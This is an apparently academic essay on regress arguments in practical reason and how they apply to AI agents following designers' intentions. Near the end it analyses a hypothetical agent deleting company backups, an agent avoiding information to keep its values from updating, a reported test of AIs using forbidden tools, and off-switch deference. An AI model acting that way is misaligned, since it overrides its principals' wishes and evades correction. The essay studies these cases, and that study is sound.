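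The principle also needs careful wording. In Smith's (1988) *Reason and Desire*, a man wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife for the insurance, but he is surely not irrational for having no desire to kill her. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, denies that there is any real requirement to take the means to an end one merely happens to desire.

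### Wanting as already being moved

Finlay denies that there is a gap between wanting the drink and being moved to insert the coin. He starts from the view, which he thinks Nagel and Korsgaard share, that desiring an end involves being motivated towards it. If this were only motivation to do the thing one desires, a father's desire that his children be happy could not move him to do anything, because their being happy is not something he can do. So he must be motivated to bring it about that they are happy. To believe that an action is a means to an end is to believe that it would help bring the end about, so motivation towards an end is already motivation towards whatever one believes to be the means.

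On this account, the coin seems remote from thirst only because of how Nagel describes the action. If someone asked the thirsty person what she was doing, she would probably say "getting a drink". Drinking also requires belief as well as desire, since she has to believe there is liquid in her mouth before she can be motivated to swallow it.

An obvious objection is that people often want things and do nothing about them. Finlay's example is Jason, who desires his brother's wife, Libby, and hides it all his life. Finlay finds Jason's motivation in his mental activity. When Jason considers a job abroad, he briefly counts the separation from Libby against it and then recoils from the thought.

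This makes Finlay's view harder to refute but weakens it as an answer to Korsgaard. Suppose a depressed woman wants to see her friends and knows that she only has to ring them, but does not ring. She may still think about ringing, and Finlay could count that as motivation, but Korsgaard would be asking about the call itself. Finlay says that seeking an end is progressive, so once someone has found a satisfactory means, she is still seeking the end only if she takes a further step or other motives hold her back. He must then say that another motive is stopping the woman or that she does not, at that moment, really want to see her friends. Neither seems right if depression has simply weakened the connection between wanting and doing. Finlay also accepts that his explanation fails if desire is something other than motivation, such as a feeling of pleasure at the thought of the end or a judgement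 that it is good.

If Finlay is right, the instrumental principle may not be a requirement, because people could not violate it. Hubin compares a principle of this kind to the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands the sun to set at about twenty to eight, when it would have set anyway. Finlay accepts this consequence, and argues in *Against All Reason* that no version of the principle meets both of the conditions he calls reasonable expectation and possible violation. Hubin keeps the principle by distinguishing a person's ends from her conduct. In his example, Amelia wants to avoid conflict with her overbearing mother but keeps saying things that provoke it.

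The regress of motivation does not depend on which side of this argument is right. A person needs no further desire to take the means to her end, whether being moved to take them is part of what wanting is or a disposition she might have lacked.

### Are desires there to stop a regress of justification?

Some Kantians think that the Humean view owes its appeal to foundationalism, the view that a chain of justification must end in something that needs no justification itself. If reasons for action have this structure, unmotivated desires look like the best candidates for ending the chain. These Kantians reject foundationalism in favor of a contextualist account, on which what needs justifying depends on the setting, and a social norm can be a reason for action without any desire of the agent's behind it. White, in *Foundationalism and the Metaphysics of Practical Reasons*, finds an implicit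 foundationalism in much other work on practical reasons, and traces it to the fear that if nothing could stop the regress, there would be no reasons for action at all.

This diagnosis is unfair to a Humean who makes only a causal claim. *Empirical and Rational Normativity* finds two claims in Hume's remark that reason "is, and ought only to be" the slave of the passions. The causal one is the Humean theory of motivation, that beliefs cannot move anyone without a desire. A Humean who makes only this claim is not using desires to justify anything, so she needs no foundations. She could accept the contextualist account of justification and still predict that someone would ignore a norm they recognised if they had no desire to comply with it or to gain anything by complying. The Kantians also need to explain what moves a person to follow a norm. If they say that the person is disposed to follow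 it, the Humean will ask why this disposition is not a desire.

Smith supports part of the causal claim without mentioning a regress. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a person who finds a mismatch has grounds for changing the belief. When the world doesn't match a person's goal, the person has grounds for changing the world instead. Smith concludes that no belief can be a motive, because a motive is a state of having a goal. But he allows that a belief might rationally produce a desire without being a motive for it.

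The causal Humean may also want to claim that every desire traces back to desires that no belief produced, but she needs separate evidence for this. If her only argument is that the questions have to stop somewhere, the Kantians' diagnosis applies to her after all. It probably applies to Hume's exercise example, which is supposed to show that ultimate ends do not depend on reason because reasons cannot go on forever. Smith adds that a rationalist could trace every action to a basic desire and still hold that reason requires some basic desires, such as a desire to promote the satisfaction of everyone's desires.

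### Where each regress stops

An end that the agent wants for itself stops the regress of ends, and a disposition to act on its ends stops the regress of motivation. The three-part agent needs both. If it values a soda at 1 and going without at 0, and believes that inserting a coin will get it a soda with probability 0.9, then inserting the coin has an expected value of 0.9, compared with 0 for walking away. The soda's value does not derive from the value of anything else, so there is no regress of ends. But the agent inserts the coin only because its decision rule picks the option with the highest expected value.

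Suppose an engineer removes this disposition and instead gives the agent a desire to take the means to its ends, worth an extra 0.05. Inserting the coin now has an expected value of 0.95, but the agent does nothing. If the engineer restores the disposition, the agent inserts the coin with or without the extra 0.05. If she also sets the value of every outcome to 0, the disposition still works but no longer favours inserting the coin over walking away.

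## Whether Carroll's regress carries over to action

Several philosophers have applied Carroll's lesson about belief to action because the two cases look alike. In Carroll's dialogue, Achilles cannot get the Tortoise to accept the conclusion Z by adding premises. Similarly, if an agent has lost the disposition to act on its ends, a desire to take the means to those ends cannot restore it.

### The Tortoise as an agent

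Simon Blackburn made the comparison in *Practical Tortoise Raising* (*Mind*, 1995), a hundred years after Carroll's original. His Achilles tries to argue the Tortoise into making a choice. The Tortoise accepts each consideration in favour of the choice as another truth, but still does not choose. Blackburn, who takes the Humean side, concludes that facts and reasoning alone never settle what someone will do, and that deliberation can end in a decision only if the person already has some concern or desire that argument did not supply.

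Suppose, for example, that the Tortoise is thirsty and knows that the path on the left leads to water. Achilles gets it to agree that it should therefore take that path, and then that it should do what it has just agreed it should do. The Tortoise writes both statements down and stays where it is. The missing step is an action, so it can't be written down like Z, the sentence that Carroll's Tortoise never accepts.

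How close this is to Carroll depends on what counts as the conclusion of practical reasoning. Brunero's *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* describes three candidates: an action, an intention, and a belief about what one has reason to do. If the conclusion is a belief, the thirsty Tortoise finished its reasoning when it agreed that it should take the path on the left, and staying put is not a failure of inference. If the conclusion is an action, the Tortoise has stopped one step short, as Carroll's does. Critics of this Aristotelian view reply that a person can reason well and still be prevented from acting, as when she decides to stand up and finds that her leg has gone numb. An intention is probably the best counterpart of Z, because it is a state of mind, like a belief, and a numb leg does not prevent her from forming it.

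In *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), James Dreier applied the comparison to the means/ends rule, or M/E, which is that a person who desires something and believes that an action will bring it about ought to perform the action. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, discusses an agent called Ann. Suppose that Ann wants to catch a train and believes that leaving now will get her there in time, but she lacks M/E and has no inclination to leave. Someone might try to help by giving her a desire to comply with M/E. She can see that leaving now would satisfy this desire too, but she still needs M/E to get from the desire and the belief to leaving.

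This is the regress of motivation from the vending machine example, and Dreier calls his version the Tortoise argument. Jollimore notes that Ann does not have to acknowledge any principle about means and ends, as long as she is motivated to act as such a principle requires. A dog that goes to the door when it wants to go out would meet this condition.

Railton (1997), in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, starts from the usual view that two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe something, whatever their personal goals. He asks whether some reasons for action could have an equally secure basis. Cullity and Gaut (1997), in the *Introduction* to the volume containing Railton's and Dreier's papers, explain that Railton considers two accounts of what makes something an agent. On the "High Brow" account,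 an agent necessarily aims at what it judges to be good, and on the "Low Brow" account, it necessarily aims at what it wants.

The Low Brow account gives the instrumental principle some protection from doubt. Someone who asks why she should be interested in following it seems to want to know what following it would do for her. An answer could interest her only if she already cared about means to what she wants, so her question undermines itself. But Railton thinks that whether the principle is justified still depends on reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together, and therefore on what we bring to that process.

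*Constructivism and particularism* makes the boldest case for transfer, holding that the lesson "carries straight across" because it concerns the norms of reasoning in general. One reason is that reasoning about what to believe may itself be practical, since it is about what to do with one's beliefs. The chapter distinguishes recognising that modus ponens is valid from reasoning with it, and borrows an analogy from Korsgaard. A traveller with a complete map still has to be able to use it, and neither a second map nor little flags marking the good routes will give her that ability. Korsgaard was writing about morality, and argues that nobody can derive an obligation to do good actions from knowing that certain actions are good. The chapter replaces "action" with "inference" in her argument and arrives at Achilles' problem.

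A person with a good map may fail to reach a town because she cannot read the map, or because she can read it well but wants to go somewhere else. Carroll's Tortoise is like the person who cannot read the map. An assistant that knows what its user meant but does something different is like the person who wants to go somewhere else, and teaching her to read maps would not change where she goes.

The chapter is also more about guidance than causes. According to the chapter, inferring is not merely a causal process, because people can infer well or badly, and Achilles needs to see that concluding Z is the thing to do. This plausibly describes a good reasoner, but it does not answer the Tortoise, who could agree that concluding Z is the thing to do and ask Achilles to write that down too.

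### Mrs. Ganderhoot at the kerb

G. F. Schueler's *Why "Oughts" Are Not Facts*, another 1995 paper in *Mind*, separates several questions that the comparison tends to conflate. Its narrator is about to cross a street when old Mrs. Ganderhoot, who has been standing on the corner in the rain, points out a series of facts about her situation. He accepts them all and agrees that they support the claim that he morally ought to help her across. There is no moral reason against helping her, so he agrees that morality requires it. There is no other reason against it either, so he agrees that he should help her, all things considered, but he then sprints across the street without her.

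Schueler finds three mistakes in Achilles' reasoning and checks whether each also occurs in the kerb example. One is to think that the argument becomes stronger when Achilles adds C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. C might help persuade a reader who had not noticed that A and B entail Z, but it only states that entailment and adds no evidence for Z.

Mrs. Ganderhoot would make the same mistake if she thought that "you ought to help me" gave the narrator a reason beyond the facts that make it true. Let F be those facts and O₁ the judgement that he ought to help given F. If O₁ were a further reason, a complete list of his reasons would contain both F and O₁. That list would support another judgement, O₂, that he ought to help given F and O₁. O₂ would be a further reason too, and so on. Schueler concludes that to make an "ought" judgement is to say that there is a reason,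 but the judgement does not itself provide one.

This is a regress of justification because the list of reasons never becomes complete. It doesn't affect whether the narrator moves. A kinder man could take Mrs. Ganderhoot's arm while having the same trouble completing the list.

Achilles also mistakenly assumes that because the Tortoise reasonably believes A and B, and they entail Z, it must be reasonable for the Tortoise to believe Z. If the Tortoise had already measured the two sides of the triangle and found that one was longer, it would do better to reconsider A and B. The corresponding mistake about action is to assume that a good reason to do something settles whether to do it. If someone had collapsed on the far side of the street and needed first aid, the narrator might have been right to leave Mrs. Ganderhoot where she was. She avoids this mistake by checking that nothing outweighs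 her claim on him.

Finally, Achilles expects logic to "take you by the throat" and force you to believe what you have overwhelming reason to believe. But people sometimes see that the evidence is overwhelming and still refuse the conclusion, because it would ruin a pet theory or a friend's reputation. The same expectation about action would rule out weakness of will, and the narrator's weakness of will is a counterexample.

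Only the last of the three mistakes is about motivation, and it involves no regress. The narrator agrees with everything and runs. He is not waiting for one more reason, or for a desire to act on the reasons he has. So the paper contains a regress and a failure of motivation, but the regress does not explain the failure.

Schueler points out that we say people ought to believe, doubt, hope and fear things as well as do them, and that we do not find it mysterious when evidence explains what people believe. For example, a coach thinks his team will not win many games because he knows that the schedule is hard and several of his best players are injured. If knowing such facts can get him to believe what he should, Schueler thinks, it should be no more puzzling that accepting a reason can get someone to do what he should.

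The coach's case is easy to understand because almost everyone who knows about sport would respond to that evidence in the same way. People respond far less uniformly to facts about an old woman in the rain. "He helped her because she was getting wet" explains a kind man's action well, but only if we take his kindness for granted. Schueler has probably shown that action is no more mysterious than belief, but not that anyone who grasps the facts will respond to them.

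### Opposite conclusions from the same regress

Dreier draws a Humean conclusion from Ann's case. Suppose Ben has M/E but does not accept a rule that tells people to help those in need. If he acquires a desire to comply with that rule, he will start helping people, because M/E leads him to act on that desire. A desire can therefore replace the moral rule, but not M/E. According to Cullity and Gaut, Dreier argues that a person must follow the instrumental principle, unlike other rules, to have any practical reasons, and that we should therefore reject moral reasons that bind people regardless of what they want.

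Logic has a similar asymmetry. Take a system in which modus ponens is the only rule. It can do without a rule for joining two sentences with "and" if it has the axiom

P → (Q → (P ∧ Q))

Given P, Q and the axiom P → (Q → (P ∧ Q)), two applications of modus ponens yield P ∧ Q, so the axiom can replace the rule that lets us infer P ∧ Q from P and Q. No axiom could replace modus ponens in this way. But someone who was certain of P and certain of Q, and would not accept P ∧ Q, would still be making a mistake, even though the axiom could replace the rule they lack. Similarly, even if a desire would get Ben to help people, he may still have been making a mistake before he had it. Dreier needs a further reason to think that only the irreplaceable rule is a requirement of reason.

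Rationalists start from the same irreplaceability but draw the opposite conclusion. *Against All Reason* describes their strategy of arguing that if people must take the means to their ends whatever they desire, then at least one norm does not depend on desire, and there seems to be no principled reason to exclude others. Korsgaard goes further. Cullity and Gaut report that she thinks a purely instrumental conception of rationality is incoherent, because the instrumental principle needs another principle to determine which ends give people reasons. Her own answer is that a person can make an end binding on herself by willing it, which requires that she be able to give laws to herself.

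Hubin answers this on the Humeans' behalf with a comparison to law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a statute is valid if it meets the tests set by a society's most basic legal rule, and that this rule, as the standard of validity, is itself neither valid nor invalid. Hubin thinks a person's ultimate ends play a similar part. Actions are rationally advisable in relation to those ends, but the ends themselves are neither advisable nor inadvisable. He accepts that this makes reasons less impressive than rationalists would like, and he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense.

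Brunero (2005) rejects both Railton's and Dreier's accounts of how Carroll's paradox relates to instrumental rationality. In Brunero's view, being instrumentally rational involves a higher-order commitment (K) to combine willing an end (E) with taking the necessary means (M). If K is treated as another element alongside E, the agent needs a further commitment, K₂, to combine E and K with M. Treating K₂ in the same way calls for K₃, and so on. The regress comes from listing a commitment to combine things as one of the things it combines, and Brunero holds that the regress does not support the view that practical rationality is only instrumental. A commitment to help people when one notices that they need help would lead to the same regress if someone listed it among its own elements.

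The same thing happens in the philosophy of logic. Logical expressivists think that knowing modus ponens is not a belief but a favourable attitude towards drawing certain conclusions from certain premises. One of their main arguments is that only this view escapes Carroll's regress. It resembles a familiar argument for moral expressivism:

1. Sincere moral judgements motivate people.
2. Beliefs alone do not motivate people.
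3. So moral judgements are not merely beliefs.

For logic, the first premise becomes that knowing modus ponens moves people to draw conclusions. The Tortoise seems to illustrate the second premise, since it acquires belief after belief but never draws the conclusion. *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress* (Besson 2019) compares the two arguments at length and concludes that the logical one fails and that knowledge of a logical principle can therefore be a cognitive state.

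The moral debate offers two replies. Nagel, John McDowell and David Wiggins, all of whom Besson cites, hold that moral beliefs can motivate. Others deny that moral judgements always motivate, and cite the amoralist, who makes them but doesn't care. The Tortoise might be an amoralist about logic. If it knows that modus ponens is valid and is still unmoved, then knowing the principle doesn't guarantee being moved, so expressivists have no such guarantee to explain by treating the knowledge as an attitude. They could answer that the Tortoise doesn't really know the principle, but they would need to show this without assuming that anyone who knows it is moved.

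So Carroll's regress alone favours neither the Humeans nor their opponents. It rules out the view that accepting statements is enough to make someone draw a conclusion or act. To reach their own positions, Dreier adds a view about which rules are basic, Korsgaard adds a view about what makes an end binding, and the expressivists add the premise that beliefs cannot move anyone to act.

### Four claims

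Someone who uses Carroll to argue about AI may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Storing a statement cannot replace a disposition to use it.
2. That disposition is not itself a belief.
3. An agent can fully understand what someone wants and be unmoved by it.
4. Advanced AI will probably be like that.

Carroll's dialogue gives good support to the claim that a stored statement cannot replace a disposition. Ann's case extends the claim from beliefs to desires. The claim does not depend on what kind of mind the agent has, so it should hold for a person, a dog or a language model. But it covers only what a statement can do while it is stored, and reading a statement can also change the reader. A pupil who hears a principle may learn to apply it, and a network that engineers train on written instructions may acquire new dispositions. The claim therefore gives no reason to think that teaching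 an agent with statements must fail.

The claim that the disposition is not a belief also needs a theory of belief. If a belief is a sentence in a store, as in the three-part agent, the claim follows. But functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can say that believing something partly consists in being disposed to reason and act in certain ways. Besson mentions Robert Stalnaker, whose functionalism relates belief to action in this way. She also mentions Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge that something is the case. On their view, Ryle's able chess player does know truths about chess, but in a way that has a special connection with playing. They could accept everything Carroll says about notebooks and still deny that we learn much about beliefs from it.

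An agent can understand a want without being moved by it, and we hardly need Carroll's regress to show this. A chess player often works out exactly what her opponent wants to do and uses this knowledge to prevent it. Nobody thinks she has misunderstood him or reasoned badly. A critic could reply that fully understanding what he wants would include caring about it. But under that definition, the critic could no longer cite an agent's good predictions and accurate explanations as proof that it understands.

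This claim is also independent of the two about dispositions. An engineer could build an agent that goes directly from believing that its user wants something to trying to supply it. The agent would do this through a disposition rather than a stored command, as Carroll's lesson requires, and it would never be indifferent to what it understood. Conversely, even if dispositions to infer turned out to be beliefs, the chess player would still understand her opponent's plan and try to wreck it.

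The claim that advanced AI will probably be indifferent is about what developers will make. In the three-part agent, the value function V could be the score or the user's intention. If a training method made V the user's intention 99 times in 100, the probability of an indifferent agent would be 1 per cent, rising to 99 per cent if it did so only once in 100. The other three claims could be true in both cases. To estimate the probability, we would need evidence about training and about how the resulting systems behave in new situations. Listing the possible value functions would not help, because training does not pick among them at random.

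### The closest parallel

Action has a counterpart of modus ponens in the instrumental principle. Cullity and Gaut compare the two and find the same structure. To be rational, someone who believes P and believes that if P then Q must either believe Q or give up one of the premises. Similarly, someone who wants an end and reasonably believes that she has found an acceptable means must either be motivated to take it or give up the end. Both requirements apply whether or not she wants to comply with them.

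In Lee's (2025) example, a person violates the practical requirement because he intends to visit Venice and believes he must buy a ticket to do so, but does not intend to buy one. He can satisfy the requirement by intending to buy the ticket or by no longer intending to go. Requirements of this kind concern how attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates such requirements from the question of whether a person ought to have any of those attitudes. The traveller could be coherent in planning a trip that he had strong reasons not to take.

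The disputes about AI usually concern an agent that is supposed to do what its designer wants. The three transitions can be set out as follows:

| Transition | The agent starts with | The agent arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | the belief that P, and the belief that if P then Q | the belief that Q |
| Instrumental principle | an intention to reach an end, and the belief that a certain action is necessary for it | an intention to perform the action |
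| Serving the designer | the belief that the designer wants D | an intention to bring about D |

The last transition is different because the agent starts with a belief about somebody else's end but has no end of its own. The man who wants to visit Venice is inconsistent if he does not intend to buy a ticket, but his neighbour, who knows his plans and does not want to go anywhere, can consistently have no such intention.

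Dreier's test gives the same result. Ann lacks the means/ends rule, and a desire to follow it does not help her. But if an agent has the rule and is indifferent to its designer, giving it a sufficiently strong desire to do what the designer meant will lead it to form a view about what that was and act on it, perhaps badly if the view is wrong. Adding this one desire is enough, so there is no regress. Giving a machine this desire is hard in practice, but not because the machine would need a second desire in order to act on the first.

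Carroll's dialogue contains a better model for the indifferent agent than the Tortoise. Before the regress begins, the Tortoise mentions a reader who accepts that Z follows from A and B but does not accept A and B themselves. Achilles grants that such a reader might exist and says he would do well to abandon Euclid and take up football. If this reader came to accept A and B, he would infer Z without any help. The indifferent agent is likewise able to reason from an end but has no end to start from. Jollimore makes a related point about belief, that purely formal methods of reasoning need something to work on, which has to come from some other method.

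The consequences of lacking each transition also differ. Something that never drew any conclusion from anything would hardly have a mind. It might store sentences, as an encyclopedia does, but we would have little reason to call them its beliefs. Something that never took any means to any end would hardly be an agent, and on the Low Brow account it would not be one at all. But an agent that ignores its designer's wishes can pursue other ends with great skill. Children do this despite their parents' plans for them, and spies do it despite the wishes of the governments that employ them. This is also possible on the High Brow account. An agent that necessarily aims at what it judges to be good will serve its designer only if it judges doing so to be good.

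An observer might even find that the indifferent agent complies perfectly with the instrumental principle. Hubin discusses the economists' doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that to prefer one thing to another is to choose it or be disposed to choose it. Under that doctrine, nobody can fail to pursue her own preferences, and an agent that cheats on its user's task prefers cheating. Hubin rejects the doctrine because it makes the principle impossible to violate. But even on his own account, an agent can ignore its designer without violating the principle, as long as it does what promotes its own ends.

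The parallel therefore holds between modus ponens and the instrumental principle but fails where the argument about AI would use it, so it is also of limited use to an optimist. She might reasonably say that an AI able to reason must have the dispositions that reasoning requires, and that a capable AI agent must also be disposed to take the means to its ends. But she can't infer from either claim whose ends the AI will pursue.

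### What an internalist can reply

A motivational internalist will say that the comparison leaves out the judgement that matters. "The designer wants D" is a report about someone else. If the agent judged that it *ought* to bring about D, it would have some motivation to do so without needing a separate desire. Carroll's regress gives this reply some support, because it requires something other than another premise but doesn't require that to be a desire. Just as a good reasoner does not need a desire for truth to get from A and B to Z, a good agent might have a disposition to pass from judging that it ought to do something to intending to do it.

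That is a coherent picture, and the three-part agent could accommodate it. An engineer would only have to let the agent's beliefs about what it ought to do fix the values in its decision rule. But to predict that an agent will serve its designer, the internalist also needs a reason to think that an agent that understands what its designer wants will judge that it ought to provide it. The chess player understands what her opponent wants without judging that she ought to provide it, and a designer's wishes may be foolish or wicked. The internalist also needs the agent's resulting motivation to outweigh its other motivations, which internalism does not guarantee. Schueler's narrator, for example, may have felt some pull towards Mrs. Ganderhoot even as he ran.

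The amoralist is a problem here too. Besson cites David Brink, who argues that an amoralist is possible, and Michael Smith, who argues that someone who is never moved by moral judgements is not competent with moral terms. If Smith is right, an agent that says "I ought to do what my designer meant" but has no motivation to do it has not really made the judgement. This saves internalism, but an observer can then no longer tell from the agent's words alone whether it has made the judgement. She would have to find out whether it was motivated, which is what she hoped to infer from the judgement.

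A rationalist can appeal instead to a connection between reasons and motivation that Cullity and Gaut describe as common ground. Something is a normative reason for a person only if awareness of it would motivate her when she was thinking fully rationally and with full knowledge. The rationalist might add that a designer's legitimate intention is a reason for any agent, so any fully rational and informed agent would be moved by it. A Humean accepts the connection but argues that an agent with no suitable ends would be unmoved however rationally it thought, so the intention is not a reason for that agent. The shared principle is a conditional, and it doesn't settle whether to affirm the antecedent, as the rationalist does, or deny the consequent, as the Humean does.

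Bernard Williams argued on the Humean side that deliberation has to work on the motivations a person already has. Cullity and Gaut think his argument leaves open the possibility of reasons independent of those motivations. If a further norm generated such reasons, following it would be part of deliberating rationally, so an argument that leaves it out of rational deliberation assumes that there is no such norm. They think Williams does put the burden of proof on those who believe in such reasons.

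Even if the rationalist meets that burden, being "fully rational" in her principle requires responding correctly to reasons as well as intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. If indifference to a good reason is irrational, a system could be excellent at prediction and planning and still not be fully rational. Jollimore points out that refusing to accept scientific evidence might be unreasonable without being irrational, and that one might take the same view of refusing moral reasons. Whether an agent that ignores its designer's legitimate wishes is irrational or only unreasonable, the rationalist still has to show that becoming better at prediction and planning would lead it to respect them.

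## Which regress an instruction to "do what I mean" faces

An engineer who worries that her agent will be indifferent to her wishes might tell it to do what she means. This idea is older than most of the debate about AI risk. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on the old Symbolics Lisp Machines called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". A programmer who got an error message could type DWIM, and the machine would try to work out what she had meant to do, which it did surprisingly often.

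In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes an AI that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. When everything King Midas touched turned to gold, he got what he asked for but not what he wanted. Gabriel thinks that to do what a person intends, an AI may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that let people understand what others imply. An AI with the goal "do what I mean" would try to do what the person intends and use the instruction as evidence of that intention.

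### The interpretation series and the obedience series

An instruction to "do what I mean", which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger discuss in their arguments for AI risk, can seem to lead to a regress. The AI has to interpret that instruction, too, as the speaker meant it. It also seems that someone must tell the AI to follow the instruction, then tell it to follow that second instruction, and so on.

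This objection runs two series together. Let G be a manager's instruction to "cut the cloud bill", the amount her company pays to rent computers and storage. The interpretation series adds instructions about how to take G:

I₁. Take G as I mean it.

I₂. Take I₁ as I mean it.

The obedience series adds instructions to follow G:

F₁. Follow G.

F₂. Follow F₁.

The interpretation series is a case of the application regress, and the obedience series is the regress of motivation with commands in place of desires. Neither is about what would justify cutting the bill. An agent can have trouble with only one of them. For example, a new employee who speaks little English may be eager to do what the manager meant but have no idea what it was, while a resentful colleague may know what she meant and still do nothing.

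Both series arise from the assumption that the agent does only what someone tells it to do, so each new instruction is one more sentence for it to interpret and obey. Suppose instead that the agent's decision rule ranks actions by how likely they are to be what the speaker meant. The manager does not have to tell this agent to follow G or to take G as she means it, because the rule already makes it act on its best guess at what she meant. That guess may be wrong, but she can then say "I meant the test machines", which gives the agent more evidence about G.

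A general regress objection would also prove too much. People shut doors when asked and dogs sit on command, which would be impossible if every instruction needed a second one about how to interpret it and a third one saying to follow it. The objector could make the weaker claim that "do what I mean" has no effect on an agent that ignores all instructions. That is true, but it is equally true of "shut the door", so it is not a special weakness of do-what-I-mean goals.

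The instruction might even help an obedient but very literal assistant. The literal meaning of "do what I mean by my other instructions" is just what the speaker wants, so the assistant would start trying to work out what she meant, and the series of interpretations would end after one step.

How well the assistant then did would depend on how well it interpreted what people meant, which researchers can measure. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave language models planning problems in which a human had told a robot one goal and kept others to herself. In one problem, the robot knew that she wanted a certain block on top of another, but not that she also wanted a second pair stacked and a further block held. Qwen had the best result, identifying 88 per cent of all the goals and 75 per cent of the hidden ones in one set of problems. In another set, Gemma identified 47 per cent of all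 the goals and 30 per cent of the hidden ones. The prompts asked directly for the human's true goals, so the lack of an instruction to look for them does not explain why models missed some.

*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) proposes measuring how an AI interprets and achieves a goal, as well as whether it achieves it. A single coefficient could hide the difference between the two regresses. The article mentions a test in which AIs under pressure used tools that testers had explicitly forbidden. That instruction seems to have left little to interpret, and an AI that scored badly for disobeying it would need a different remedy from one that misread vague requests.

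### Cutting a cloud bill

Suppose the agent that receives the manager's instruction can either delete some idle machines, which would save $300 a month, or delete the company's backups, which would save $900. It believes with probability 0.95 that she meant something like deleting the machines, and with probability 0.01 that she meant something like deleting the backups.

If the agent's decision rule maximises savings, the agent deletes the backups. To prevent this, an engineer might give it the belief "I ought to do what was meant". The agent may then correctly conclude that it ought to delete the machines. But the rule depends only on savings, which are still $300 for the machines and $900 for the backups, so the agent still deletes the backups. A belief could affect the choice indirectly, by changing the savings the agent expects. For example, if it came to believe that the manager would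 restore the backups at great expense, it would expect to save less by deleting them.

An agent that maximises the probability of doing what was meant deletes the machines, and it does not need the added sentence. A third design gives weight to both:

score = savings + *w* × probability

The machines score 300 + 0.95*w* and the backups score 900 + 0.01*w*. These are equal when 0.94*w* = 600, so the choice flips at *w* = 600/0.94, or about 638.

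| Decision rule | Score for the machines | Score for the backups | What the agent deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only | 300 | 900 | backups |
| Probability only | 0.95 | 0.01 | machines |
| Both, with *w* = 500 | 775 | 905 | backups |
| Both, with *w* = 700 | 965 | 907 | machines |

A weight of 700 is enough here but might not be in other cases. If deleting the backups saved $9,000, *w* would have to exceed 8,700/0.94, or about 9,255. An agent that cares somewhat about what people mean may therefore behave well until it could gain a lot by ignoring what they mean.

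The added sentence does matter if the decision rule uses the agent's beliefs about what it ought to do. Let *c* be the agent's confidence that it ought to do what was meant, and let *w* = 1,000*c*. When *c* is 0.5, the agent deletes the backups, and when new evidence raises *c* to 0.7, it deletes the machines. A motivational internalist has this kind of agent in mind. The agent still does not need a belief that it ought to consult its beliefs about what it ought to do, because consulting them is part of the rule. Richard Loosemore, a critic of arguments for AI risk, would have checking code compare an AI's plans with what people intended. This code likewise protects the backups only if its result affects what the agent does.

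*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses agents that learn moral facts from experience and update their values accordingly. Such an agent may have a reason to interfere with its own learning. While *c* is 0.5, its current rule scores deleting the backups higher than deleting the machines, so the agent might avoid reading a memo that would raise *c* to 0.7 and lead it to delete the machines instead.

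These agents behave differently because the example gives them different rules. It can't show which rule, if any, describes a real system.

### Wanting whatever they meant

"The agent wants what she meant" could mean that the agent wants the same thing for itself or that it wants her to have it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee. If the robot simply copied that desire, it would want coffee for itself, which would help no one. They propose instead that the robot should always aim to optimise reward for the human, and get better at this as it learns what the human's reward is.

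The robot might instead want its owner to have coffee, whether or not she still wants it. This goal is easier to mistake for the right one, because as long as she wants coffee, the robot behaves just like one that wants her to have whatever she wants. If she switches to tea, it keeps bringing coffee, even though it understands that she has changed her mind.

The cloud agent could likewise want to do whatever the manager meant, or it could want to delete idle machines, which is also what it thinks she meant. Both versions start by deleting the machines, and no test of their choices before she corrects them would tell them apart. If she then says that she meant unused software licences, the version that wants to do whatever she meant will switch to those, and the other will keep deleting machines.

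*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the more flexible aim with an envelope in a safe deposit box. The designer has written what she wants on a piece of paper inside the envelope, and the AI has to maximise whatever the paper says without seeing it. If the AI starts making paperclips and she says this isn't what she wrote, it stops, because it has learned something about what the paper says.

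An instruction to "do what I mean" might cover everything the speaker values or only what she meant by her latest request. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* recommends the second, more modest version, in which the AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say and does not try to learn their values. Ordinary predictive learning would teach the AI what people mean, while getting it to "want" to act on this would be a separate engineering task. This division closely matches the one between the regress of justification and the regress of motivation. The post accepts that the approach fails if the AI "won't even try to fulfill your wishes".

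### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the flexible aim into mathematics. In what researchers now call an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability *b*(θ) for each possible θ and updates it by Bayes' rule when it sees her do something:

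*b*′(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) × P(her action | θ)

If this were the robot's last move, it would choose the action *a* with the highest expected reward, Σ *b*′(θ) × R(*a*; θ). When it has more moves to come, it also considers what it could learn from her before acting.

In the three-part agent, θ would be something the agent has beliefs about, and the value function V would be reward according to the true θ. The human's intent is therefore part of the objective, and the robot needs no command to pursue it. An instruction is just one of the human's actions that give evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward also gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, although neither is an explicit goal.

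*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same researchers, works out when such a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an action that it thinks will be worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and she always decides correctly, she allows it only when it is worth 10, so deferring to her has an expected value of 6. If she decides wrongly with probability ε, that value falls to 6 − 10ε, and the robot still prefers deferring to acting at once as long as ε is below 0.4.

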